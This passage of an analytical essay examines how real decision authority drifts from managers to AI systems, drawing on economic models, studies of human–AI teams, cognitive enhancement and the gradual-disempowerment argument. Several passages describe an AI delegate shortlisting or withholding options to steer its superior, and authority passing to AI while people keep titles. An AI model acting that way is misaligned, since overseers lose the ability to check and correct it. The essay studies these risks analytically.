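In the model, a superior sometimes gives up formal authority as well. Aghion and Tirole find two main benefits. First, a human delegate works harder when he has a guaranteed right to decide, because his effort will often be wasted if his boss can overrule him. Second, people value having a say over matters that affect them, so an employer who grants it can attract them more easily or pay them less.

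Neither benefit obviously applies to an AI agent. It can work just as thoroughly on a proposal that somebody may reject, and it doesn't need the promise of formal authority to take the job. Its superior can therefore keep the right to overrule it without reducing its effort. If this is correct, real authority should usually move to AI well before formal authority, which may never move in many organisations. There are other reasons to hand over formal authority, though, such as speed. A firm that sets thousands of prices an hour cannot have a person approve each one.

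Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between full control and full delegation. The delegate may act without asking, and the superior may step in afterwards, at a cost. Suppose stopping a project halfway costs £20,000. If the delegate's choice is £5,000 worse than hers, she lets it stand, and if it is £50,000 worse, she stops it. This works well for rare, large mistakes, but it doesn't protect her against an AI that makes hundreds of choices a month, each slightly different from what she would have wanted and too small to be worth reversing.

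### Who answers the hard questions

Aghion and Tirole's model has one superior and one delegate. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) asked how introducing AI changes the ranks of a whole economy. They started from the knowledge hierarchy, which the economist Luis Garicano described in 2000. In this type of organisation, workers deal with routine problems and pass those they can't solve to "solvers", who know more. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described such a role in 1924 when he said that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions".

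Much of the knowledge in these organisations is tacit, which means that people gained it by experience and cannot fully write it down. Nobody can therefore tell beforehand who will be able to solve a problem, and somebody has to try. Let z be the share of problems that a worker can solve alone, and h the share of a solver's working time that each request for help takes up. A worker asks for help with the remaining 1 − z of the problems, so one solver can serve this many workers:

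n = 1/(h(1 − z))

If h is one half, a solver can serve five workers who can each solve 60 per cent of their problems, or twenty who can each solve 90 per cent. Better workers ask for help less often, so she can share her knowledge with more of them.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and can do either job. They assume that computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource. In the outcome a competitive market reaches, no human worker knows more than the AI, and no human solver knows less. What happens to people therefore depends on how much the AI knows.

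A basic AI has about as much knowledge as the people who were workers before it arrived. It takes over routine work, and the best human experts turn to helping with the problems it can't solve. Companies then need more people to solve these problems, so the most knowledgeable workers move up into that role. The remaining workers lose out because the experts who used to help them are now busy with AI. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors used to do.

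An advanced AI knows as much as people who were solvers before it arrived. It answers the questions of the least knowledgeable workers, and the less knowledgeable human solvers move into routine work. In an example from Ide and Talamàs, knowledge is spread evenly across the population and h is one half. About 24 per cent of people are solvers before AI. Once an AI can solve 85 per cent of problems, at most 15 per cent of people can still be solvers, and once it can solve 99 per cent, at most 1 per cent can.

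The few people left at the top do very well for a while. Someone who can solve every problem would help 13 AI workers when the AI can solve 85 per cent of problems, and 200 when it can solve 99 per cent. She gets the same number of hard questions in both cases and earns the same pay, which is higher than it was before AI. When the AI can solve everything, she gets no questions. Ide and Talamàs find an abrupt change at that point, with the most knowledgeable people certain to lose. A human expert's income may therefore not show how close the AI is to solving everything.

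They also consider an AI that can only advise, either because it lacks the ability to work independently or because regulators forbid it to. Total output is lower than with an AI that can also work independently, but the least knowledgeable people gain more, since the AI helps them without competing for their work. In a knowledge hierarchy, the adviser is the solver, who occupies the upper layer, so limiting AI to advice would keep it out of the lower layer but still let it take the higher one.

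### Answering is different from commanding

A solver in this model answers hard questions but does not give orders. She may be like a specialist whom a family doctor phones about a strange rash. The doctor still decides on the treatment. Similarly, an organisation could depend on AI to answer all its hardest questions while people choose what to do with the answers.

Aghion and Tirole's model explains why this separation is difficult to maintain. Workers ask for help with problems they can't solve themselves, and often they can't judge the answers either. A family doctor who asks how to treat a rash can at least see whether it clears up. A finance director who asks an AI how to restructure a pension fund may not know for twenty years whether the advice was good, and until then she can only approve it or seek a second opinion.

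The knowledge hierarchy also leaves out setting goals, the first part of leadership. Ide and Talamàs state that their model doesn't explain where opportunities for production come from. In the model, problems arrive, everyone agrees on what counts as a solution, and each solution is worth the same. A hospital board that has to choose between a new cancer ward and a shorter waiting list for hip operations faces a different kind of problem, which knowing more than everyone else would only partly settle.

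### When neither side knows more

The ranking also depends on knowledge being a single scale, so that the more knowledgeable party can solve every problem the less knowledgeable one can. Ide and Talamàs (2026) dropped this assumption in *The Turing Valley*, where each problem requires two kinds of knowledge. The AI has more of one kind and people have more of the other, so neither can be ranked above the other.

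The AI tries each problem first and refers its failures to a person. In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, both can solve 30, only the AI can solve 40, only the person can solve 15, and neither can solve the last 15. If the person picked problems at random from the full set, she would solve 45 per cent of them. After the AI has solved its 70, she can solve half of the remaining 30. Her time is better spent because the AI has removed more problems she couldn't have solved (40) than problems she could have (30).

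Progress in the AI's weaker area can make her time even more productive. Suppose the AI learns to solve 8 of the 30 problems that reach her, including 2 that only she could solve and 6 that nobody could. She can solve 13 of the remaining 22, so her success rate rises from 50 to 59 per cent. Fewer problems need a human, but she produces more per hour. This depends on her and the AI being unable to combine partial solutions. If they could combine them perfectly, they would already have been solving those 6 problems together, and the AI's progress would reduce the value of her work.

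The AI handles routine matters and brings the exceptions to a person. Because it goes first, it decides what she sees. This gives it a good deal of real authority, even though she looks like the boss and knows more than it does about half the subject. In the model, the AI always knows when it has failed. If it instead wrongly believes that it has solved a problem, she never hears about it.

### Withholding authority to keep people trying

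A company can resist the drift towards AI by leaving decisions with people, even when the AI is better at them. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to find out when this is worthwhile. In their version, the AI works for the owner and finds the best option for the firm with probability E, at no extra cost. A human employee who makes an effort finds her own favourite option with probability e. The owner chooses which of the two makes the final decision.

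If the AI has the last word, the employee's work matters only when the AI has failed to find an answer, so she makes less effort and may "fall asleep at the wheel". If she has the last word, her effort always matters, and she can overrule the AI if she dislikes its choice.

A numerical example, with the same kind of assumption as before about the burden of effort, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the AI finds the firm's best option 80 per cent of the time, and the employee would find an answer equally often if she had no AI to fall back on. Her favourite option gives the firm 90 per cent of the greatest possible gain, while the firm's best option gives her only 30 per cent of what she would get from her favourite.

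| Who has the last word | How often the employee finds an answer | Firm's gain, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The employee, without an AI | 80% | 72% |
| The AI | 16% | 83% |
| The employee, with the AI in reserve | 61% | 86% |

When the employee decides and the AI is the backup, she finds an answer less often than the AI does, and her choices are slightly worse for the firm. The firm still gains more by letting her decide, because both she and the AI are then looking for an answer. When the AI makes the final decision, the firm has almost no backup if it fails.

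The advantage disappears once the AI can find the best option about 88 per cent of the time. Athey and colleagues show that giving the AI authority is always best if its success rate is at least as high as the employee's congruence with the firm, which is 90 per cent in this example. Their argument is therefore a reason to delay giving AI authority, and it weakens as AI improves.

It also leads to some odd recommendations. A firm that lets an AI make the final decision might prefer a less reliable one than it could buy, so that the staff stay alert. With the numbers above, an AI in charge would have to succeed 61 per cent of the time before the firm was better off than with no AI. A firm that leaves the final decision to its staff might choose an AI whose proposals they particularly dislike, to give them a reason to come up with something better. The problem behind these recommendations is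 practical, though. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey sees the paper as a response to firms' need to motivate people differently when AI does parts of their jobs.

The solution requires a superior who benefits from keeping the employee attentive. An owner can do this for a manager, and a board can do it for a chief executive. If the board members also rely on AI to report on the chief executive's performance, they may need somebody to keep them attentive too.

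### Who writes the list of options

In all these models, a superior is informed only if she knows how good every option is. She knows much less than that from reading a proposal carefully. For example, an AI might find twenty ways to cut a hospital's costs and show the director three. She may study the three for a week, reject two for excellent reasons, and never learn that she would have preferred one of the other seventeen. In a sense she still made the decision, as she would say herself.

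A delegate may have good reasons for a short list, since twenty options would take the director a month. Aghion and Tirole also identify a bad reason, which is that a delegate may gain by withholding information that would help his superior find her best option. Sharing it benefits him only if the value to him of her choice, as a share of the value of his own favourite, exceeds his chance of finding that favourite and getting it approved. If that chance is 50 per cent, her choice must be worth more than half as much to him as his favourite. If it is 95 per cent, he does better to keep quiet unless their interests are nearly identical. This reasoning applies to an AI only if its training has left it with aims that differ from its user's. If it has, a more able AI has a stronger motive to leave things out.

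Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Park also considers the vendor that sells the AI, which trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty in a stage called alignment. The customer can change the model's instructions but can't undo that training. There may therefore be some recommendations the model won't give however the customer asks, and the customer has no list of which ones.

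Park gave four models 20 business scenarios, each with two defensible options, then added pressures such as a crisis or a strong competitor to see whether their recommendations would change. Two of the models were versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model, from before and after alignment training, so any difference between them came from that training. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude were at least as rigid, but the evidence that alignment made them so is indirect because outsiders cannot see their earlier versions. In another task, where the models ranked the groups affected by a decision, alignment changed which groups came first but did not make the models neutral between them.

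Park also calculates how far a model must move from its usual behaviour before it reverses a recommendation. A model that favours one option 90 per cent of the time has to move 0.51 on Park's scale, and one that favours it 99 per cent of the time has to move 1.61, about three times as far. Both models would usually give the same answer, so a customer would probably discover the difference only when circumstances changed and that answer became wrong.

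Some of this rigidity is desirable. Most owners would want an AI that won't recommend hiding a safety defect, even if a manager tells it to. Real decisions seldom come down to two options in a short text, and Park's results do not cover companies that run a model on their own machines and control its alignment. Still, a board that asks who has real authority over its decisions may have to consider its managers, the AI they use, and the company that trained it.

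### Taking authority back

Real authority that drifted to an AI without any formal decision should, in principle, be easy to recover. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes treating it as an adjustable weight. The organisation keeps an independent method of reaching a recommendation and combines the two:

final decision = weight × AI's recommendation + (1 − weight) × independent recommendation

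If an AI advises an investment fund to hold 60 per cent of its money in shares, an independent method recommends 40 per cent, and the AI's advice has a weight of one quarter, the fund holds 45 per cent. The weight rises as the AI's record improves and falls when evidence suggests the AI is less reliable. The AI's stated confidence does not count as evidence of its reliability.

Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations. It did best when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back to the independent method did better. In a replay of historical market data, the policy's investment results were competitive. These tests suit the method because a fund can hold 45 per cent of its money in shares, whereas a decision such as whether to appoint a finance director is all or nothing. A company could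 use the weight to decide how often a person investigates a decision from scratch, but that would need a different test.

If the people who used to produce the independent recommendation have left, or have spent five years approving the AI's figures, the company may also have no alternative to use when it sets the weight on the AI's recommendation to zero. A real manager who has stopped following a subject may need years to relearn it, whereas the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model can raise E whenever she likes by making more effort.

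### How often approval is a formality

The models show that it can be rational to approve an AI's proposals without checking them, but there is little direct evidence of how often people do so. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026), a working paper, screened 6,096 records on AI and the design of work and reviewed 120 papers in detail. Of these, 87 dealt with the psychological and social effects on workers, and only 14 dealt with who has the authority to decide. Espinal Maya considers decision authority the most consequential of the review's five topics, and the evidence on it much too limited.

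The available evidence is mixed. Research that Dixon cites finds that people sometimes rely on algorithms too much, sometimes abandon them after seeing an error, and respond differently depending on how the advice is presented. Amazon's warehouse managers, who often overruled the staffing software, knew their buildings well (high E in the model) and did not always share the software's aims (low congruence). Under the model, these are the conditions in which a superior should overrule most often. An executive who approves an AI's forecast of currency movements is in nearly the opposite position and so should overrule less often.

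A manager's approval rate is a poor guide to how much real authority her delegate has. She approves a proposal when she doesn't know her best option, and also when she does know it and the delegate has proposed the same thing. In the first example, she approves 94.5 per cent of the weaker delegate's proposals and 98.6 per cent of the stronger one's. An auditor would hardly notice the difference, although the delegate's real authority has risen from 22.5 to 81 per cent. She approves 90 per cent of proposals from the AI whose congruence is really 0.3. This is the lowest of the three rates, so the approval rate alone would make her look most careful when supervising that AI.

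An organisation would learn more by slipping a few proposals with known faults into the ordinary flow and counting how many its managers catch. It could also ask managers to write down their own choice before they see the AI's. Either test would measure E, the probability that the superior knows enough to disagree. Requiring a human to review every decision does not raise E by itself. Both tests take time, though, which the organisation probably adopted the AI to save.

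## Enhanced people and people who lead with AI

A leader who knows a subject well can disagree with her AI, which makes it hard to turn her into a figurehead. As AI systems improve, fewer unaided people will know enough to disagree with their AI. People who want humans to stay in charge could try to raise the leader's mental capacity, or give an unenhanced leader AI help of her own.

### Drugs

Some healthy people already take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. They mostly use methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, and modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled the experiments on healthy, rested adults. Methylphenidate improved scores on cognitive tests by 0.21 standard deviations on average and modafinil by 0.12,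 while amphetamine had no clear effect. The larger gain would lift an average person above 58 per cent of people who had taken nothing. It would equal about three points on an IQ scale, although the tests covered narrower skills such as recall and sustained attention.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people a harder task, the knapsack problem. They had to pick the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit, much as a manager divides a fixed budget among projects. Participants spent more time and made more moves on the drugs than on a placebo, but their moves were less productive. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate. The drugs might help an executive get through a long audit, but little evidence suggests they would help her choose a strategy.

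### Brain implants

The best-known brain implant comes from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016. A surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot threads fine electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When the patient tries to move a hand, software turns the activity of neurons near the electrodes into cursor movements. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and got his implant in January 2024.

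Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's announcements, counted 21 recipients of Neuralink's brain implant in January 2026. By November there were more than 30, and American regulators had allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, whose results could support an application to sell the device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling the muscles (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) points out that permission to run a trial is not approval of the implant.

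Engineers rate these devices in bits per second, a measure of how quickly and accurately the user selects targets on a screen. In 2017 the best of three volunteers with an earlier type of implant reached 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that the company produced the figure itself and that laboratories use different tasks, so the threefold gain in nine years is only a rough estimate of progress. Neuralink says an able-bodied person with a mouse manages 8 to 10, so its best patient points and clicks about as well as an ordinary office worker, or slightly better.

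Other implants restore speech or typing. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports on a man who has used a speech implant independently every day for two years and works full time. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a device that let one paralysed person type 22 words a minute, with errors in fewer than 2 words in 100. These implants greatly help people who had lost the ability to communicate, but most healthy managers can already talk and type faster.

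No implant is known to have improved reasoning in a healthy person. Neuralink's implant carries signals out of the brain but does not improve the thinking that produces them. Contrary Research notes that the company has tested it in people with paralysis, and plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive enhancement only after showing that the technology is consistently safe. The closest result is from a 2018 study in which Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35 per cent. This is encouraging for people with damaged memories, but a searchable archive would help a healthy executive much more.

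Musk hopes that implants will eventually let people keep up with AI by merging with it. He has often argued that people are held back by how slowly they can get their thoughts into a machine. Neuralink has built a prototype that lets a patient start an AI agent by thinking the words "Hey Neuralink" and a task, according to NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026).

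For a healthy leader, though, slow communication is a small part of the problem. *Think Fast*, by the rival implant company Paradromics, puts transcribed human speech at about 40 bits per second, several times Neuralink's record. Paradromics reports over 200 bits per second for its own device, but it measured this by playing sounds to sheep and decoding them from the animals' brains. That tests how much information the device can carry, not how fast a person can form an instruction. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), use a stricter way of counting. They estimate that human thought and action run at only about 10 bits per second, and they expect an implant to hit the same limit. A faster connection would save a chief executive part of the perhaps ten seconds it takes to ask an agent for three ways to close a factory, but choosing one may take the rest of the week.

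### Embryo selection

During in vitro fertilisation, a clinic usually produces several embryos. It can calculate a polygenic score for each, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait such as intelligence, and the parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over a random choice is:

gain = i × r × σ

Here i is the expected gap, in standard deviations, between the best embryo's score and the batch average. For the best of ten it is 1.54. The correlation between score and IQ among siblings is r, and σ is the standard deviation of their IQs. Siblings differ less than strangers do, so 12 points is a reasonable value for σ, compared with 15 in the general population. If r is 0.2, the gain is 1.54 × 0.2 × 12, or 3.7 IQ points. Choosing from twenty embryos would raise the gain only to 4.5 points.

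Most of the dispute is about r. *Embryo selection*, an online cost-benefit analysis, estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 points with the best polygenic score available in 2016, and at most 9 with a perfect one. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, puts the maximum at 6, based on a large study of siblings in which common genetic variants explained only 14 per cent of the differences in test scores. The polygenic score available when the critique appeared explained 4.9 per cent, which gives 3.6 points by the same method.

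According to the critique, one person's IQ result typically differs by 8 points between two tests a month apart, so the gain would be smaller than the noise in the test. This comparison slightly understates the value of embryo selection, because noise averages out over many tests and decisions, while a genetic advantage would remain.

*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (April 2026) gave a higher estimate. It compared 5,378 pairs of siblings, which largely rules out family background as an explanation. After correcting for errors in short cognitive tests, it found an association of about 0.45 between polygenic score and general ability. If that figure can be used as r, the best of ten embryos would gain 8.3 points. The effect was about a third weaker in African Americans, which would reduce the gain to about 5.5.

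RiotIQ's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* connects the study with Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection and therefore benefits from a high estimate, but the finding held up with a second score built from public data. The correction for test errors may also explain some of the disagreement, since a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to about 20 per cent of the variation in ability, while the critique's maximum of 14 per cent applies to scores on imperfect tests. Until researchers without a stake in the business repeat the analysis, any estimate from 3 to 8 points is defensible.

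Even 8 points would only slightly improve someone's chances of becoming a leader. Given the correlation of 0.27 that Judge, Colbert and Ilies found between intelligence and leadership, someone 8 points ahead of a rival has a 54 per cent chance of ranking higher as a leader. Parents may also care more about other traits, such as health. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes companies that rank embryos by expected health. If health and intelligence scores were unrelated, the embryo ranked first of ten for health would also rank first for intelligence only a tenth of the time.

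A child born in 2027 from an embryo that parents chose at the end of 2026 would turn 40 in 2067, and might not want to lead an organisation. Editing many genes at once might produce larger gains, but SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* quotes the company's view that this "may be quite a few years away". An edited child would take just as long to grow up.

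### Whether enhanced people could keep up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared these routes in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that biology could eventually produce people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Laboratories might, for example, turn cells from selected embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them, and select again. This would fit several generations of selection into a few years because nobody would have to grow up in between. The final generation would still need about two decades to mature, however, and Bostrom expected machines to become much more intelligent than these people, because computers can be far larger than brains, their components work much faster than neurons, and programs can be copied exactly.

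The ability to copy AI systems matters especially in organisations. A company that finds an excellent AI manager can install it in fifty branches the next day, but it can't copy an excellent enhanced person, who may also resign.

Bostrom was also sceptical of implants for healthy people, because a screen and a keyboard provide most of the benefits without surgery. He thought it would be difficult to stay ahead of AI through enhancement, since more intelligent scientists would also build better AI sooner.

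Advocates of enhancement reply that ordinary people may not be able to control superhuman AI, so even a slow route to better human judgement is worth taking. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), favour using the time to make people more intelligent. This plan is more coherent than racing AI, because biological enhancement would lose the race, but it depends entirely on the halt. If AI development continues at close to its present speed, a child with an extra 8 IQ points will enter a labour market in which AI systems have had twenty more years to improve. Enhanced people might well lead many organisations if governments do stop it for several decades, since they would not have to compete with AI for the posts.

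### The assistants and doubles of chief executives

Leaders can use AI now, without waiting for surgery or a new generation. Mark Zuckerberg's AI agent at Meta already gets him company data faster and helps him prepare for meetings with staff, according to bzh.life's *Meta розробляє ШІ-клона Марка Цукерберга, який буде спілкуватися з працівниками*.

In a large company, facts usually reach the chief executive through several layers of managers, each of whom can leave something out. A chief executive who gets them directly from such an agent knows more and can overrule those managers more often, so he gains real authority over them. But the agent now selects what he sees, so he may lose real authority to it. He can use the agent's account to check a division head's, but he needs some other way to check the agent.

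The bypassed managers also supplied objections. Uzzi (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, accepts that AI can remove costly bottlenecks but warns that leaders may lose the dissent and competing views that lead to better decisions. A regional manager who spends a week gathering sales figures may add a note saying that the plan the figures are meant to support will fail. An agent can produce the same figures in a minute and could also argue against the plan, but only if somebody has asked or designed it to.

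Meta is separately building a digital double of Zuckerberg to talk to employees. It is training the double on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy, and plans to use his image and voice. The double is meant to help employees feel more connected to him, according to Mediafax's *Meta creează o clonă digitală a lui Mark Zuckerberg*, which relays reports from the Financial Times and The Guardian. The Information reports that other companies are testing similar doubles to answer staff questions, charm customers and speak on investor calls.

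The agent helps with decisions, while the double takes over part of the work of getting people to act on them. Using a double is nearly the reverse of Altman's plan to keep the public role for himself and leave the decisions to an AI. A chief executive could use both, but would then have to decide what was left for him to do.

### How well people and AI work together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but better than either alone when the person was.

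Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI alone scored 73 per cent, people alone 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. People who know a subject well are apparently also better at telling when to trust the AI.

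The results also differed between decisions and creative tasks, and leaders do plenty of both. Combinations tended to lose on decisions, where people choose from given options, and did better at creating things such as texts and images. However, few of the experiments covered creative tasks, and the average gain on them was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble gave more favourable results. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, asked 776 of its professionals to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Pairs with AI did hardly better than individuals with AI, but they were the most likely to produce an idea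 in the top tenth. The AI also helped technical specialists suggest more commercial ideas and commercial staff suggest more technical ones. A chief executive who came up through finance might therefore get better ideas about products by using AI. But the experiment did not test AI working alone, so it cannot show how much the people added.

Two medical trials by Goh and colleagues did test the AI alone. In 2024 they reported that doctors scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnoses with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The doctors gained little from using GPT-4, even though it scored 16 percentage points higher on its own than the doctors without it. In 2025 the team tested decisions about what to do next for a patient, which seldom have a single right answer. GPT-4 improved the doctors' scores by about 6.5 percentage points, to about the same level as GPT-4 alone. Management decisions are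 probably more like these than like diagnoses, but even here the researchers found no clear benefit from adding a doctor to the AI.

The most direct evidence about people who run businesses comes from Kenya, where Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI mentor based on GPT-4. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did better with it, and those who had been struggling did worse. An AI adviser may therefore widen the gap between good and bad leaders, because leaders still have to choose which advice to follow. Most of these trials used models from the GPT-4 generation. Later models give better advice, which should help people who follow it but makes it harder for anyone to improve on it.

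### When to overrule a better adviser

Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no choices, such as whether to approve a loan, and a manager is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a case that fools the AI is no more or less likely than any other to fool her. Out of 100 choices, on average:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
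| Manager is right | 63 | 7 |
| Manager is wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 choices, and she is right on only 7 (about 21 per cent). If she always overrules the AI, the share of correct decisions falls from 90 to 70 per cent. If she overrules it on a random half of the disagreements, the share is 80 per cent.

Overruling helps only if she can tell which cases the AI has got wrong. Suppose she overrules it in 60 per cent of the disagreements in which she is right and 10 per cent of those in which she is wrong. In every 100 choices, she then corrects 4.2 mistakes and adds 2.7, which brings the total correct to 91.5 per cent. If she instead overrules it in 20 per cent of the disagreements in which she is wrong, she adds 5.4 mistakes, and the total falls to 88.8 per cent. To improve on the AI's choices, she must be nearly four times as likely to overrule it when she is right as when she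 is wrong.

Her position would be weak even if her errors were not independent of the AI's. If she were right in every case the AI got wrong, she would still be right in only 10 of 40 disagreements. An AI that is more accurate overall must be right in more than half of the disagreements. A somewhat more intelligent manager would face the same problem. If an enhanced manager were right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the AI would still be right in 69 per cent of their disagreements.

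In practice a manager often has clues about when the AI is likely to be wrong. She may know that a borrower's biggest customer went bankrupt this morning, or that the AI wasn't trained on businesses of this kind. She can overrule the AI in those cases and accept its judgement in the rest. Her own confidence is a less reliable clue, because she probably feels sure of herself in many of the 27 cases where she is wrong.

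Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, names five ways to divide decisions between people and AI. In "Pure Human" decisions, people keep AI out. In a "Centaur", a person leads with AI's help. In a "Co-equal" arrangement, either can change the direction of the work. In a "Minotaur", the AI leads and people handle exceptions or keep a formal power to overrule it. In "Pure AI", people stay out of the decision.

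Jadad's "Pure AI" applies when human involvement would predictably make the outcome worse, because people would slow the process, act inconsistently or introduce bias. Examples are trading within fractions of a second and stopping cyberattacks that unfold faster than a security team can respond. It also applies to slower decisions, such as the loan manager's, when she adds more mistakes than she corrects by overruling the AI. People can still design the system, set its limits and audit it afterwards.

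The same test can exclude AI. Jadad thinks a chief executive who has closed a plant should tell the affected workers herself, because a human taking responsibility is part of what makes the decision acceptable. "Worse" therefore has to cover more than accuracy, and people will disagree about how much the other considerations should count. The framework is conceptual, and Jadad acknowledges that the five arrangements may not differ consistently in performance once researchers account for a task's stakes and complexity.

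### The record in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov helped start "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament that people and computers could enter in any combination. They beat teams that included grandmasters because they were better at deciding which program to consult and which positions to examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the computer could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

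For some years, this was the standard example of why AI would make people more valuable. But the programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person could add little or nothing to the best of them at normal playing speeds. Human choices mattered for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, but the great majority of top-level games there now end in draws. Human help clearly improved on the best machine for perhaps fifteen or twenty years.

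The partnership between people and AI should last longer in business than in chess. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. In business, markets change, some of the facts are only in people's heads, and the result of a decision may take ten years to appear. An AI also cannot practise the same merger repeatedly. But a human executive gets few chances to learn from mergers too, so these differences may slow the improvement of AI more than they protect the human partner.

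### A lasting arrangement or a stage

Human–AI teams look temporary for decisions with a right answer that somebody can eventually check. If the AI in the loan example improves from 90 to 99 per cent and the manager stays at 70, she is right in about 2 per cent of their disagreements. Even if she knew exactly when to overrule it, she could correct only 0.7 mistakes in every 100 choices. At some point, her salary or the time she takes costs more than those mistakes. Such teams could still last a long time in work where the AI lacks information that people have, but they could end within a few years in areas such as pricing or routine lending.

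The example does not apply to decisions about what an organisation is for, such as the hospital board's choice between a cancer ward and shorter waits for hip operations, because nobody can score the answers. The board's members also offer more than accuracy, since they can represent patients and taxpayers, who can remove them. A partnership in which people choose the goals and AI works out how to reach them could therefore last indefinitely, even if the AI is better at every measurable task.

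The partnership might change, though. Jadad warns that leadership can gradually shift to the AI while people keep their titles, and a board whose performance nobody can measure cannot easily find out that it has stopped contributing.

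## Whether competition would favour organisations led by AI

A board that no longer contributes can stay in place for years if it doesn't harm the company's performance. But if the board slows the company down, the company may lose customers to a rival that leaves its decisions to an AI. Many predictions that AI will lead organisations depend on this kind of competitive pressure, so they would hold even if hardly anyone wanted AI to lead.

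Suppose three companies sell roof tiles. One lets an AI decide which building projects to bid for and at what price. That company answers builders within a minute, while the other two take two days because a sales director approves every bid. The faster company wins customers and spends less on managers, so it can cut its prices and grow. The second company copies it, and the third keeps its sales director and shrinks. If this happened in enough industries, AI would run much of the economy, even if the owners were only trying to keep up with their competitors.

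For this argument to work, organisations led by AI must do better than rivals whose human leaders also use AI. Customers, investors and imitators must also notice the difference and act on it.

### Three versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people can steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. Even a dictatorship needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has some reason to educate them and keep them content. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so companies need people as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, these needs would weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have much less reason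 to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to those that hand control to AI. Tax and regulation add to the pressure to use AI, since employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but face few such requirements for AI. Companies may also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over. For example, a firm that stopped hiring junior managers in 2027 would have few experienced candidates for its top posts in 2045, even if AI had turned out worse than it hoped.

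People could be disempowered even if no AI seeks power. In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, they may get richer while deciding less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them.

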